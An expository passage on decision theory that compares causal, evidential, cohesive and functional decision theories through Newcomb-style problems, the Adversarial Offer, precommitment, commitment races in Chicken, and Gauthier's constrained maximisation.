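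If the man thinks Death will probably be in Aleppo, the causal formula favours staying in Damascus. But leaning towards staying is evidence that Death's book lists Damascus, which makes Aleppo look safer. When he leans towards Aleppo, the reverse happens. Philosophers call this *decision instability*. Yudkowsky and Soares see it as a fault in how causal reasoners imagine alternatives, since the man reasons as though Death could foresee everything he does except his final decision.

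In Death in Damascus, Death finds both the causal reasoner and the evidential reasoner, and no third option would have saved either of them. The case therefore does not show that anyone can exploit the causal reasoner.

*Why Take Both Boxes?*, by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells, introduced the *Frustrater*, a game with a safe option. An agent may take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. The boxes contain $100 between them. If the predictor expected her to take one box, the whole $100 is in the other, and if he expected her to take the envelope, each box contains $50. Whatever her beliefs, the U values of the two boxes add up to 100, so at least one is 50 or more and beats the envelope. But if the predictor is right 90% of the time and his errors fall equally on the other two options, a box pays only 0.05 × $100 + 0.05 × $50, or $7.50, on average. The Adversarial Offer has the same structure,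 except that the safe option is to walk away, and an agent who doesn't take it loses money on average.

Spencer, in *An argument against causal decision theory*, adds a choice between two rooms, the first containing $35 and the second containing the Frustrater. A causal reasoner expects that in the second room she would choose a box and probably find it empty, so she takes the $35, although the envelope there would have given her $40 for certain. Spencer argues that a rational agent never prefers a sure sum to a choice in which she could secure a larger one. An agent who distrusts her later self might reasonably take the smaller sum, but he thinks a perfectly rational agent has no need to protect herself from her own choices.

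Spencer doesn't think that exploitability by itself refutes the theory. He describes a two-stage case, based on one of Ahmed's, in which an agent can secure a gain of $25 but instead takes a certain loss of $15. With suitable beliefs, her earlier self does better by taking two boxes whatever her later self does, and her later self does better by betting that the predictor was right whatever her earlier self chose. By each self's own calculation, both would be better off if both chose otherwise, so the agent is in a Prisoner's Dilemma with herself. Spencer considers both choices rational. He denies that the same defense applies to the two rooms, where the earlier and later selves value every combination of choices alike and both rank everything available in the second room above the $35.

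The researcher Stuart Armstrong devised a repeated version. In each round, Ruth says "zero", says "one" or leaves. If Carl predicted the word she says, she loses 1 and they play again. If he did not, she wins 3 and the game ends. At least one word always has an even chance or better of differing from his prediction, so she values the round at 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 or more, and plays. Against a perfect predictor, she loses every round and never stops. Against one who is right 90% of the time, she loses an average of nine rounds before the win that ends the game, for an average net loss of 6.

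That calculation leaves out what happens after a lost round. If Ruth expects to keep playing, she should count those later losses as an onlooker would. Against the 90% predictor, losing this round would then cost her 1 now and 6 later. At even odds the round is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 7, or −2, so she leaves at once. But if she expects to leave after one more round, playing is worth at least 1 again. She therefore keeps losing indefinitely only if she looks just one round ahead or keeps wrongly expecting to stop after the next one. If she looks just one round ahead, experience doesn't help, because she holds Carl's latest prediction fixed each time she chooses, however much evidence she has that he predicts well and however a record of her past moves affects his accuracy.

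### Can the buyer hide her choice?

Carl has to predict Ruth, but Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that any advantage over guessing is enough. A causal theorist who denies that he can do this must hold that Ruth is completely unpredictable. People are rarely that unpredictable, even when they try to be. Most players fall into patterns in rock-paper-scissors, which has a similar structure. One online program had played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost. If the buyer is a deterministic computer program and Carl has its code, he can predict it perfectly. A theorist who still ruled out prediction would have to say that no such program can follow causal decision theory, which would be strange.

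A fair coin that Carl cannot predict would protect Ruth. At least one box always contains money, so a coin finds the $3 at least half the time, and she gains $0.50 or more on average. The difficulty is that the causal formula never gives her a positive reason to toss it. The U of a coin toss between the boxes is

½U(box 1) + ½U(box 2),

which cannot exceed the U of the better box. She is willing to toss the coin only when the boxes are exactly tied, and even then an agent who settles ties alphabetically is following the theory just as faithfully. Carl can also upset a tie by always leaving an extra cent in one of the boxes.

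Ahmed thinks a man facing Death in Damascus should obviously use such a coin if he has one. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, finds indifference more plausible. If Death is in the city the man would otherwise choose, the coin lowers his risk of dying from 1 to 1/2. If Death is in the other city, the coin raises his risk from 0 to 1/2. Indifference looks expensive in Carl's accounts, where the coin raises Ruth's average from −$0.25 to at least +$0.50.

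Oesterheld and Conitzer extend the argument to agents who might toss a coin whenever they are indifferent. Carl can watch Ruth and empty both boxes if he sees her toss a coin. Tossing it would then *cause* the boxes to be empty, so she chooses without it and the original argument applies. Ruth could try to randomise in her head, where Carl can't watch, but he might be able to detect that too. Oesterheld and Conitzer see no reason to think that detecting it is harder than predicting a deliberate choice.

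A newer defence holds that causal reasoning is itself a way of randomising. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) considers a related two-stage problem and gives the agent a button that switches her current choice between one box and two. A hidden timer makes the choice final at a moment she can't foresee. Each tentative choice makes the other option look better, so she keeps pressing the button. Her final choice depends on when she presses it and when the timer runs out, and distractions or an uncomfortable chair can affect the timing of each press. Neal concludes that forbidding her to randomise means forbidding her to use causal decision theory. He leaves open whether the same argument would show that the Adversarial Offer cannot exist.

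The argument applies to a person who keeps recalculating until time runs out, but not to a buyer who calculates once from her initial beliefs and whose choice may be easy to foresee. Neal thinks that predicting the recalculating agent with even 80% accuracy would require a detailed simulation of her thoughts, but Carl needs only 51%. Results from rock-paper-scissors suggest that choices can be that predictable even when they feel random to the person making them. If the buyer is a deterministic program, Carl can run a copy and see where its recalculations end.

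Someone might accept all this but object that such cases are as irrelevant to judging the causal theory as performance underwater is to judging a car. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that their offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show the causal theory at its best. Predictable agents also need a theory that helps them choose well.

### Stable choices and longer deliberation

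Many causal theorists would object that Ruth calculates from her first beliefs and buys without considering her intention to buy as evidence about the boxes. One way to account for this evidence is to require *ratifiable* choices. An option is ratifiable if it still has the highest U when the agent assumes that she will choose it. Taking both boxes is ratifiable in Newcomb's problem, but no option is ratifiable in the Adversarial Offer. If Ruth assumes that she will buy the first box, the second looks better, and vice versa. If she assumes that she will decline, she concludes that Carl has probably filled both boxes, so she would rather buy.

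If Ruth can toss an unpredictable coin, buying each box with probability 1/2 becomes ratifiable. But Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a seller who leaves both boxes empty whenever he predicts that the buyer will randomise. If Ruth assumes that she will toss the coin, she would now rather buy nothing, so again no option is ratifiable. She could avoid this only by hiding that she is randomising.

Brian Skyrms, Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce instead treat deliberation as a process that continues until it settles. In Solomon's description, the agent calculates the U of each option, becomes somewhat more confident that she will choose the best one, and revises her beliefs about the prediction accordingly. She repeats these steps until another round would change nothing. In Death in Damascus, a man who starts out uncertain ends up giving each city probability 1/2 and is indifferent between them.

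This procedure does better in a case by Andy Egan. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like a world without them, but he thinks that only a psychopath would press it. In Solomon's version, dying is worth −1,000 to Paul and a world without psychopaths is worth 100. He begins 95% sure that he isn't one, so U is 45 for pressing and 0 for not pressing. But if he counts his inclination to press as evidence, he ends up only about 5% likely to press. Joyce argues in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory* that Egan misapplied the theory by making agents choose before they had processed all their information.

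That answer does not carry over to the Adversarial Offer. As Ruth leans towards one box, the other looks better, so she settles at even odds between them. Each box then has a U of at least $0.50, against 0 for declining, so she still buys after using all her information, even though declining is the only way to avoid the loss. She makes at least $0.50 on average if Carl cannot foresee her final pick between the boxes, but loses $0.25 on average if he foresees it 75% of the time.

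In *Dutch-Booking CDT*, an argument he later revised, Abram Demski describes taking money from an agent that has reached even odds in Death in Damascus. As the agent picks a city, he offers it a bet that costs 1 and pays 3 if it survives. The agent thinks it has a 1/2 chance of surviving, so it values the bet at 1.5 and accepts. Once it has acted, it expects to die, so it accepts 0.5 from Demski in return for promising to pay him 3 if it survives. The two payments of 3 would cancel, so the agent loses 0.5 whether it lives or dies. One reader replied that an agent that keeps reconsidering might never decide.

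Simon Huttegger has developed a form of deliberation under which causal and evidential decision theory give the same advice in Newcomb problems. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) extends it to unstable problems. Such agreement would close the gap between present and past choices that Demski's bets exploit.

Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, denies that the best causal theory recommends buying a box. He requires an act to have the highest U given the agent's beliefs at the time of choice, not her beliefs before deliberating. Neither buying nor declining meets this requirement, so he concludes that Ruth should remain undecided. If Carl cannot foresee how her indecision will be resolved, she makes a profit and does better than an evidential reasoner, so she has no reason to pay on Monday.

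Schwarz says that if Carl can foresee it, the problem has no stable solution, but that not buying is still intuitively better than buying. That may be right, but it doesn't follow from the causal formula, since at least one box has a U of $0.50 or more under any beliefs, so he needs a further principle for ranking unstable options. He also considers the view that the norms of rationality neither forbid nor permit anything here. Paying the $0.20 would then be sensible for someone who knows she will foolishly buy a box on Tuesday.

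He finds a case from Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle* more puzzling. Ruth takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap A for B, B for C or C for A. The predictor has put nothing in the box he expects her to end up with, $100 in the next one and a debt of $100 in the third. Suppose she has taken A. If the predictor expected her to keep it, B contains $100, and swapping leaves her with $40 instead of $0. If the predictor expected her to swap, A contains the debt, and swapping leaves her at −$60 instead of −$100. Swapping is better by $40 either way, so Ruth, as a causal reasoner, swaps. The predictor expected this, so she loses $60. An evidential reasoner keeps the box and breaks even.

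Here Ruth's second choice is stable, so longer deliberation cannot help. Schwarz compares her position to a two-boxer's. The predictor expected her to swap, so he put a debt in the box she first takes, whereas he puts nothing in an evidential reasoner's box. Lewis defends two-boxing in the same way, but here the defence has to account for a loss that Ruth could have avoided by keeping what she had. Gallow himself urges causal theorists not to despair. He thinks they should learn from the case when a choice among a few options counts as part of a larger choice.

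### More cautious versions of the causal theory

Solomon traces the appeal of the Frustrater's envelope to risk aversion. He uses Lara Buchak's formula, which starts with an option's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much. With r(p) = p², uncertain improvements get less weight than their probability. If an agent gives probability 1/2 to a forecast that she will take the envelope and 1/4 to a forecast of each box, each box is worth (0.75² + 0.25²) × 50, or 31.25, and the envelope is worth 40. If she deliberates until her beliefs settle, she ends up about 85% likely to take the envelope. Solomon leaves open whether such caution is rational. If it isn't, he says, causal theorists can dismiss the intuition in favour of the envelope as a familiar mistake.

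The same formula gives less protection in the Adversarial Offer. If P is the probability that a box contains the $3, buying it is worth −1 + 3P². At P = 1/2 that is −0.25, so a risk-averse Ruth who thinks the boxes are equally likely to contain the money declines. But once she expects to decline, she thinks there is a 75% chance that both boxes are full. If Carl's errors fall evenly on the other two options, each box has an 87.5% chance of containing the money. Buying is now worth −1 + 3 × 0.875², or about 1.30, so she wants to buy. Her beliefs are stable only when she is about 95% likely to buy.

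Carl can also raise the prize. At least one box always has P of 1/2 or more, so any prize above $4 makes a box attractive to Ruth whatever she believes. He can profit from such a prize if his accuracy exceeds 75%. At 80%, a prize of $4.50 gives some box a risk-weighted value of at least 0.125, while Ruth loses 10 cents on average. If she were not cautious, any accuracy above 50% would be enough to guarantee him a profitable sale.

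Oesterheld and Conitzer see more promise in *imprecise probabilities*. Ruth may have no good basis for an exact probability that Carl predicted one box or the other. She could instead use several probability assignments and judge each option by its lowest expected value among them. If one assignment gives the first box less than a 1/3 chance of containing the $3, and another does the same for the second box, the worst-case expected value of each purchase is negative, so she declines. In Newcomb's problem she still takes both boxes, because that is $1,000 better under every assignment.

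Borchert (2023) defends a similar approach to the Frustrater and thinks it also applies to the Adversarial Offer. In such cases, the evidence can establish how likely a prediction is given a choice, which is all an evidential reasoner needs, without establishing the prediction's unconditional probability, which a causal reasoner needs.

This would let someone take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and still take the envelope in the Frustrater, a combination that attracts some decision theorists. In *Newcomb, Frustrated*, Borchert and Spencer combine the two problems to show how hard it is to justify both choices. A buyer who judges options by their worst case will also refuse both of Carl's two boxes, which are nearly opposite bets, since whenever one is empty the other is full. Some philosophers hold that a rational agent must always accept at least one of a pair of opposite bets. Refusing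 both keeps her safe from Carl, but the same rule makes her refuse good bets from honest sellers whenever she knows too little about the odds.

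## Binding oneself before the prediction is made

A causal reasoner can avoid many of these losses without giving up causal decision theory. Ruth can remove the tempting option, or attach a penalty to it, before anyone forecasts her choice. This step, called a *precommitment*, affects the forecast, so the causal formula counts that effect in its favour.

### What binding is worth, and when

Suppose Newcomb's predictor scans Ruth's brain on Tuesday, fills the boxes on Wednesday and lets her choose on Thursday. On Monday, a lawyer offers her an unbreakable contract to take only the opaque box. The predictor is right 99% of the time about people with and without such contracts, so Ruth expects $990,000 if she signs and $11,000 if she doesn't sign and takes both boxes. She should therefore pay up to $979,000 for the contract. If the predictor's accuracy is q, her limit is (2q − 1) × 1,000,000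 − 1,000 dollars. If the predictor could also read the contract, and so could not be wrong about Ruth if she signed, the contract would be worth $989,000.

By Wednesday, Ruth would refuse the contract even if it were free. The scan is over, so signing cannot put money in the opaque box, and it would cost her the $1,000 in the other box. Timing matters in the desert ride too. An honest traveller loses $10,990 on average and a causal reasoner loses $990,000, so before the driver judges her, Ruth should be willing to pay up to $979,010 to make her promise binding.

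| When Ruth gets the offer | Binding herself to one box | Binding herself to pay the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Before the forecast | Gains $979,000 on average | Gains $979,010 on average |
| After the forecast | Loses $1,000 | Loses $1,000 if he is driving her, otherwise nothing |

Yudkowsky and Soares use such offers to distinguish Newcomb's problem from the smoking lesion problem, which looks similar. In the smoking lesion problem, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer. Choosing to smoke is therefore evidence of a bad outcome, just as taking both boxes is. But a causal reasoner would turn down a contract never to smoke, however early the offer came, because signing it would not remove the lesion. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the predictor responds to what she learns about the agent's future choice.

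### What makes a commitment credible

Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) is the classic study of how people gain by limiting their own options. For a commitment to work, Ruth must be unable to undo it, the other player must see it, and she must make it before that player moves.

A deposit is a common way to make a commitment hard to undo. When Carl moves first in the donation game, Ruth gains 1 by keeping what he gave her instead of giving back. If keeping it would forfeit a deposit of slightly more than 1, she gives back. Carl foresees this and gives, so both end with 2, and Ruth recovers her deposit. The deposit works even if they never meet again, whereas her reputation can serve as a pledge only if people she deals with later will learn what she did.

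Whoever holds the deposit must be unwilling to bargain. Suppose Ruth promises a friend $1,001 if she takes both of Newcomb's boxes. When she comes to choose, the friend will get nothing if she takes one box, so he would accept $500 to release her from the promise. She would then take both boxes and end up with $500 more than if she had taken only the opaque one. A predictor who foresees this deal leaves the opaque box empty. Ruth needs someone with fixed instructions, such as a notary, or a court that will enforce the contract even if both parties later want to change it.

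A shop with a time-locked safe can make its commitment visible by posting a notice on the door that the staff cannot open the safe. The lock protects the money with or without the notice, but only a robber who knows about the lock has a reason to stay away.

Hotels take a guest's card details before handing over the key, because details offered at checkout would come too late to reassure them. Ruth can't give a similar guarantee in the desert, since she has no money with her and no court will learn of her promise. Schelling remarked that a company's right to be sued is a power to make promises, because few people would lend to a company they could not sue.

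### Can an intention do the work?

Ruth would save the lawyer's fee if she could simply make up her mind on Monday. The philosopher Gregory Kavka tested this idea in 1983 with his toxin puzzle, which Spohn (2012) retells in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow that will make you feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check your intention, and you keep the money whether or not you drink. Kavka ruled out outside help, such as a side bet or a hypnotist.

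At noon, drinking the toxin can only make a causal reasoner sick, so she will not drink it. She knows this at midnight, so she seems unable to intend to drink, just as Parfit's traveller could not decide in the desert to pay later. Kavka concluded that people cannot form an intention just because having it would benefit them, and that they need reasons for the act itself.

Edward McClennen disagreed about what those reasons can be. Ruth is a *sophisticated* chooser, meaning that she foresees her later choices and picks the best plan she will carry out. McClennen defended *resolute* choice, in which an agent adopts the best plan and later sticks to it because she adopted it, even where she would have chosen differently without the plan. A resolute agent drinks the toxin and pays the driver. McClennen thought she does better by her own standards, and she spends nothing on locks and lawyers.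 Critics ask what reason she has to drink at noon, when the money no longer depends on it. She has to treat her past plan as a reason in itself, which causal theorists reject.

David Gauthier argued in his later work that we should judge plans rather than single acts. On this view, an agent should carry out a plan if doing so leaves her better off than if she had never adopted it. Ruth should pay the driver because she is better off alive and $1,000 poorer than dying in the desert. She should also drink the toxin, because $10,000 and a few hours of sickness are better than neither.

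The same test has a different result when a threat fails. Suppose Ruth planned to retaliate if Carl seized her property, and he seized it anyway. Retaliating leaves her at −6, but she would have been at −5 without the plan, so she should abandon the plan. If she planned to refuse blackmail and Carl demands money anyway, she loses 100 by refusing and 10 by paying, so she should pay. Gauthier's later view therefore makes her promises believable but not her threats, and if Carl knows she holds this view, he can still seize her property or blackmail her.

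### Acting as if bound

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne defended standard decision theory using cases where binding oneself would help. In their central example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one, ever faster. The pieces are worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on to her, but if she accepts infinitely many, she loses 10. Each piece is worth taking whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends up with −9. If she could bind herself, she would stop after some finite number. They concluded that Eve does badly because she cannot bind herself, not because the theory she follows is at fault.

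Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, replies that telling Eve she would do well if she could bind herself is like telling her she would do well in some other situation. The defence would also hurt causal theorists. Evidential reasoners who can bind themselves before looking avoid their losses in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. A causal reasoner cannot avoid losses by binding if the predictor made the forecast before the reasoner was born, since no contract the reasoner signs can affect it.

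Meacham grants that nobody should blame a theory for a loss that every theory would incur. But he constructs a rule, *cohesive decision theory*, that avoids Eve's disaster without any binding. Let a strategy *s* assign an act to every decision problem the agent might face. The agent performs the act that belongs to a strategy with the highest value of

C(s) = Σ P₀(w : s) u₀(w),

where *w* ranges over the ways the world might be, P₀(w : s) is the probability the agent initially gives to *w* on the supposition that she follows *s*, and u₀(w) is the value she initially gives to it. The supposition can be causal or evidential, so the rule comes in two versions. In effect, the agent does what she would have bound herself to do at the start. Unlike a resolute chooser, she needs no willpower and no actual plan.

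Critics ask why she should rely on her initial beliefs when she now knows more. Meacham answers that a strategy can prescribe different acts for different evidence, so what she learns still affects what she does. But it does not change how she ranks the strategies. Someone who finds that ranking unreasonable given her current beliefs will not find this answer very satisfying.

Fisher's *Disposition-Based Decision Theory* repairs an earlier proposal by Gauthier. Fisher holds that an act is rational if it comes from the disposition that would have been best to have at a certain critical point, which in Newcomb's problem falls before the visit to the predictor. He doubts that intuitions about cases can decide between this view and causal decision theory, and argues instead that his view better suits the purposes for which people actually use the notion of rationality.

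Spohn, once an ardent two-boxer, tries to reach the same result with purely causal reasoning. In the toxin puzzle, he treats the decision before midnight as an event separate from the drinking. That decision causes both the scanner's reading and the later act, so a causal reasoner who compares the effects of the possible decisions decides to drink. For Spohn, having decided includes refusing to reconsider, so at noon she drinks without further thought. He treats Newcomb's problem the same way, arguing that an early decision to take one box influences the predictor and later causes the choice.

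People usually learn about the boxes only when they are standing in front of them, too late to bind themselves before the prediction. Spohn suggests that a rational person was committed to one box all along and discovers this by deliberating, much as people have settled beliefs about whether polar bears live in Africa without ever having considered the question. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account. If Ruth finds no such commitment in herself, Spohn has given her a reason to wish she had decided earlier, but no reason to leave the $1,000 now.

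An agent who follows functional decision theory does not need to decide before the prediction is made. Yudkowsky and Soares treat a choice as the output of a fixed procedure. Two calculators that add 6,288 and 1,048 both give 7,336, although neither affects the other, and a good predictor is like a second calculator running the agent's procedure. The agent asks which output of the procedure would have the best results, given that every accurate model of it would produce the same output. She therefore takes one box in Newcomb's problem, but she still smokes in the lesion problem, where nothing models her choice. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares name Spohn, Meacham and Gauthier among those who had proposed related ideas.

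This requires the agent to reason in an obscure way. If her procedure in fact outputs "one box", she must work out what would follow if it output "both", which is a mathematical impossibility. Schwarz objects that in ordinary mathematics anything follows from an impossibility, including that the opaque box contains a round square. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of such reasoning, but point out that mathematicians reason usefully about conjectures that may turn out to be false. Schwarz wonders why the agent doesn't instead suppose that she is the kind of person who takes both boxes, which is at least possible.

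He also gives a case in which the theory seems too demanding. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He thinks his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than never have lived. So he has children, although his choice cannot affect whether he was born. A causal reasoner in his place would not have children and would be content.

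### A peppermint on Thursday

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a more modest change to causal decision theory, in which the agent always follows the policy she would have bound herself to before her first decision in the scenario. They test it by adding a trivial decision to Newcomb's problem. On Thursday, Ruth decides whether to eat a peppermint, with little idea of what is coming. On Friday, the predictor scans her, and on Saturday she faces the boxes. Before Thursday's decision, she would have wanted to bind herself to taking one box, so on Saturday she takes one. Without the peppermint decision, her first decision comes after the scan, so she takes both. The change therefore makes her choice of boxes depend on whether she faced an earlier decision that should be irrelevant.

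Cohesive decision theory passes this test because it always starts from the agent's initial beliefs, whether or not anyone offers her a peppermint. But if "initial" means at the start of her life, the causal version of the theory has the same problem with a forecast made before she was born. An agent who follows functional decision theory takes one box in every case, because her choice doesn't depend on when the forecast was made. The table compares the rules.

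| Rule | Scan, then boxes | Peppermint, scan, then boxes | Forecast before birth | One-stage Adversarial Offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal theory, act by act | Both boxes | Both boxes | Both boxes | Buys |
| Causal policy fixed before the first decision | Both boxes | One box | Both boxes | Buys |
| Cohesive theory, causal version | One box | One box | Both boxes | Declines |
| Functional theory | One box | One box | One box | Declines |

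The last column shows why choosing policies does not help Ruth in the one-stage Adversarial Offer. She makes only one decision, so her policies are her three acts. Carl has already made his prediction, so one of the boxes still looks worth more than its price, and she buys it. A policy would protect her only if she evaluated it from a time before Carl's prediction. Then she would count its effect on him, and buying either box would have a U of −$0.25.

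In the two-stage version, choosing a policy on Monday stops the buyer from paying $0.20 to cancel Tuesday's offer, since declining both offers is free. This removes the certain loss. But Carl made his prediction on Sunday, so to the buyer, a policy of buying one of the boxes on Tuesday still seems better than buying neither. Oesterheld and Conitzer also ask what happens if the buyer's wife makes Monday's decision, using their joint account and the same beliefs and decision theory as the buyer. It is unclear whether the buyer's policy should then start from the wife's decision or the buyer's own.

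### What a causal reasoner would turn itself into

A computer program that can rewrite its own code can bind itself without a contract. Suppose Ruth is such a program and can change her code at noon. If a predictor will copy the code at one o'clock, rewriting it to take one box causes him to fill the opaque box. If he copied it at eleven, nothing she does at noon affects the contents, and a rule to take one box would cost her $1,000. By causal decision theory, the best new code therefore takes one box against predictors who learned about her after noon and both boxes against everyone else. *Son of CDT*, an article on the reference website Arbital, gives this successor its name.

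Whether the new Ruth takes one box or both depends on when the predictor got his information, not on when he makes his forecast. If he predicts her choice at three using the copy of her code from eleven, she still takes both boxes. He may foresee from the old code that she will rewrite herself at noon, but he will also foresee that her new code makes an exception for predictions based on the old one.

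*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) shows how a blackmailer could exploit the exception. A researcher has the source code of a wealthy trading program. He can release a virus that will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the program pays him $100 million within a day. He will release it only if he is quite sure that the program will pay, as a causal reasoner would. If he based his prediction on the original code, letting the program rewrite itself afterwards does not help, because a program that follows causal decision theory would choose a new version that still pays him.

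Yudkowsky and Soares think a theory is a poor candidate for the true theory of rational choice if its followers should abandon it at the first opportunity. Some causal theorists, including Burgess and Joyce, accept that rational agents can be inconsistent over time in this way. How much this harms an agent in practice depends on how much others already know about the agent. A new program can rewrite itself before anyone has studied it, but everyone who might want to predict an old program may already have a copy.

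Others see the rewriting as a concession that the rival theories are better. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, disagrees, arguing that causal decision theory already recommends that an agent commit herself when she gains from how the commitment changes others' treatment of her. She has no comparable reason to act as if bound when she had no chance to influence anyone. A reader objected that an agent who makes enough such commitments will in practice behave like a follower of the rival theory. That seems right only for predictions made after she commits.

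### When both sides can commit

So far only Ruth has had a chance to bind herself. If Carl can too, commitment can be dangerous, as the game of Chicken shows. Ruth and Carl speed towards each other, and each can swerve or drive on. *Elements of Game Theory* (2015) gives these payoffs, with Ruth's first.

| | Carl swerves | Carl drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruth swerves** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **Ruth drives on** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

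If Ruth visibly locks her steering wheel first, Carl gets 2 by swerving and 1 by driving on, so he swerves and she gets 4. Carl would have liked to do the same to her, so each has a reason to lock first. If both lock their wheels before seeing what the other has done, they crash. Refusing to play amounts to swerving, so it doesn't protect a player from an insistent opponent.

Suppose neither can see the other's commitment in time, and a driver who has not committed swerves. Let p be Ruth's probability that Carl has locked his wheel. Then

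U(lock) = 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p

U(don't lock) = 3(1 − p) + 2p = 3 − p.

Locking is better whenever p, the probability that the other driver has locked, is below 1/2. If each driver thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the other has locked, both lock and both crash. The payoffs are the same as in the original game of Chicken, with "lock" in place of "drive on", so the chance to commit has only moved the game to an earlier time.

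DiGiovanni argues that non-causal theories do not remove this problem. *Updateless* agents follow the policy that looked best before they learned about their present situation. Some people hope that these agents will not need to race, because they can always act as a wiser earlier self would have bound them to act. This would prevent careless commitments by agents who had overlooked a fair solution. But an updateless agent also ignores what it learns about the other's demand whenever using this information would weaken its own position. Two such agents therefore still face a simultaneous game of Chicken, and each will drive on if its initial beliefs make the other seem likely to swerve.

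Functional decision theory would help if the two drivers reasoned the same way, since each would then see that driving on meant a crash. But two agents who accept the same theory may describe the problem differently, notice different evidence or start from different beliefs. DiGiovanni adds that an agent who expects the other to give way has an incentive to make its reasoning independent of the other's.

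This difficulty does not arise in the donation game, where both players prefer mutual giving to mutual keeping and can each commit to give if the other does. In Chicken, the players disagree about which good outcome to aim for. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which works to prevent disastrous conflicts between AI systems, notes in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that credible commitments could help such systems cooperate but could also let them lock in incompatible demands.

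DiGiovanni expects fair demands to be more common than greedy ones because more agents will accept them. But a commitment to insist on a fair share avoids conflict only if nearly everyone else makes a compatible commitment. Yudkowsky has proposed a series of fallback offers. If the other side rejects a split worth 100 to each, you offer one worth 98 to you and 99 to them, then 96 and 98, and so on. If both sides do this, they should reach an outcome better than open conflict, and neither gains by starting with a greedier demand.

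DiGiovanni objects that a party who expects the other to back down may refuse to take part, fearing that this protection against conflict would encourage the other to demand more. The other could promise not to demand more, but would then have to prove what it would have demanded without the protection, which is much harder to show than a locked steering wheel.

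## When a disposition shows

A disposition to cooperate is harder to check than a locked steering wheel. A stranger who wants to know whether Ruth will return a favour may have only her manner and a few minutes of conversation to go on. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), written before he turned to judging plans, Gauthier asked whether a cooperative disposition could still benefit the person who had it if other people could recognise it only some of the time.

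### Constrained and straightforward maximisers

Gauthier compared two kinds of agent. A *straightforward maximiser* always does what is best for her given what she expects others to do, so in the donation game she keeps. A causal reasoner who cares only about the payoffs in the table is a straightforward maximiser. A *constrained maximiser* gives to people she believes are also constrained maximisers, as long as the terms are roughly fair, and keeps with anyone else.

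Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. If nobody can tell the two kinds apart and constrained maximisers give to everyone, a constrained maximiser averages a payoff of 3r − 1 and a straightforward maximiser 3r. If everyone can tell them apart, the constrained maximiser averages 2r and the straightforward one gets nothing. Esmaeili (2021), in *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained*, explains that the usual argument for straightforward maximisation leaves out this second case, because it assumes that an agent can take advantage of constrained maximisers without their noticing her disposition.

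Real people fall in between. Gauthier called them *translucent* because others can detect their dispositions better than by guessing, but not with certainty. To cover any Prisoner's Dilemma, he set the payoff for defecting against a cooperator at 1 and for cooperating with a defector at 0. Mutual cooperation yields u'', and mutual defection yields a smaller payoff, u'.

Let p be the probability that two constrained maximisers who meet recognise each other and cooperate. Let q be the probability that a constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward one takes him for one of her own kind while he sees through her, so that he exploits her. In every other meeting both players get u'. The average payoffs are

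constrained: u' + rp(u'' − u') − (1 − r)qu'

straightforward: u' + rq(1 − u').

A constrained maximiser gains u'' − u' whenever she cooperates successfully and loses u' whenever someone exploits her. A straightforward maximiser gains 1 − u' whenever he exploits someone. Constrained maximisation is the better disposition when the first line exceeds the second, and dividing through by rq(u'' − u') turns this into Gauthier's condition:

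p/q > (1 − u')/(u'' − u') + (1 − r)u'/[r(u'' − u')].

The first term on the right compares the gain from exploiting someone with the gain from cooperating. The second term is the loss from being exploited, and it grows as constrained maximisers become rarer.

With u' = 1/3 and u'' = 2/3, the condition becomes p/q > 1 + 1/r. If half the population are constrained maximisers, successful cooperation must be more than three times as likely as exploitation. If only a tenth are, it must be more than eleven times as likely.

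The condition is slightly easier to meet in the donation game. Adding 1 to each payoff and dividing by 4 converts the game to Gauthier's scale, with u' = 1/4 and u'' = 3/4, and the condition becomes p/q > 1 + 1/(2r). Suppose p is 0.8, q is 0.3 and half the population are constrained maximisers. In the original payoffs, a constrained maximiser averages 0.5 × 0.8 × 2 − 0.5 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.65, and a straightforward one averages 0.5 × 0.3 × 3 = 0.45. With the same p and q, the advantage disappears once fewer than 30% of the population are constrained.

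Gauthier left out the possibility that a constrained maximiser misjudges another constrained maximiser and keeps while the other gives. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds this accidental exploitation to the model and examines what values p and q can take.

In the donation game we can include such mistakes by replacing p and q with a single accuracy. Let each player read the other's disposition correctly with probability s, independently of what the other sees. A constrained maximiser gives to whoever she reads as constrained, and a straightforward one always keeps. Their averages are

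constrained: 2rs − (1 − r)(1 − s)

straightforward: 3r(1 − s),

so constrained maximisation does better when s > (1 + 2r)/(1 + 4r).

| Share of constrained maximisers | p/q needed, u' = 1/3 and u'' = 2/3 | p/q needed, donation game | Accuracy s needed, donation game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 6 | 0.857 |
| 30% | 4.33 | 2.67 | 0.727 |
| 50% | 3 | 2 | 0.667 |
| 90% | 2.11 | 1.56 | 0.609 |

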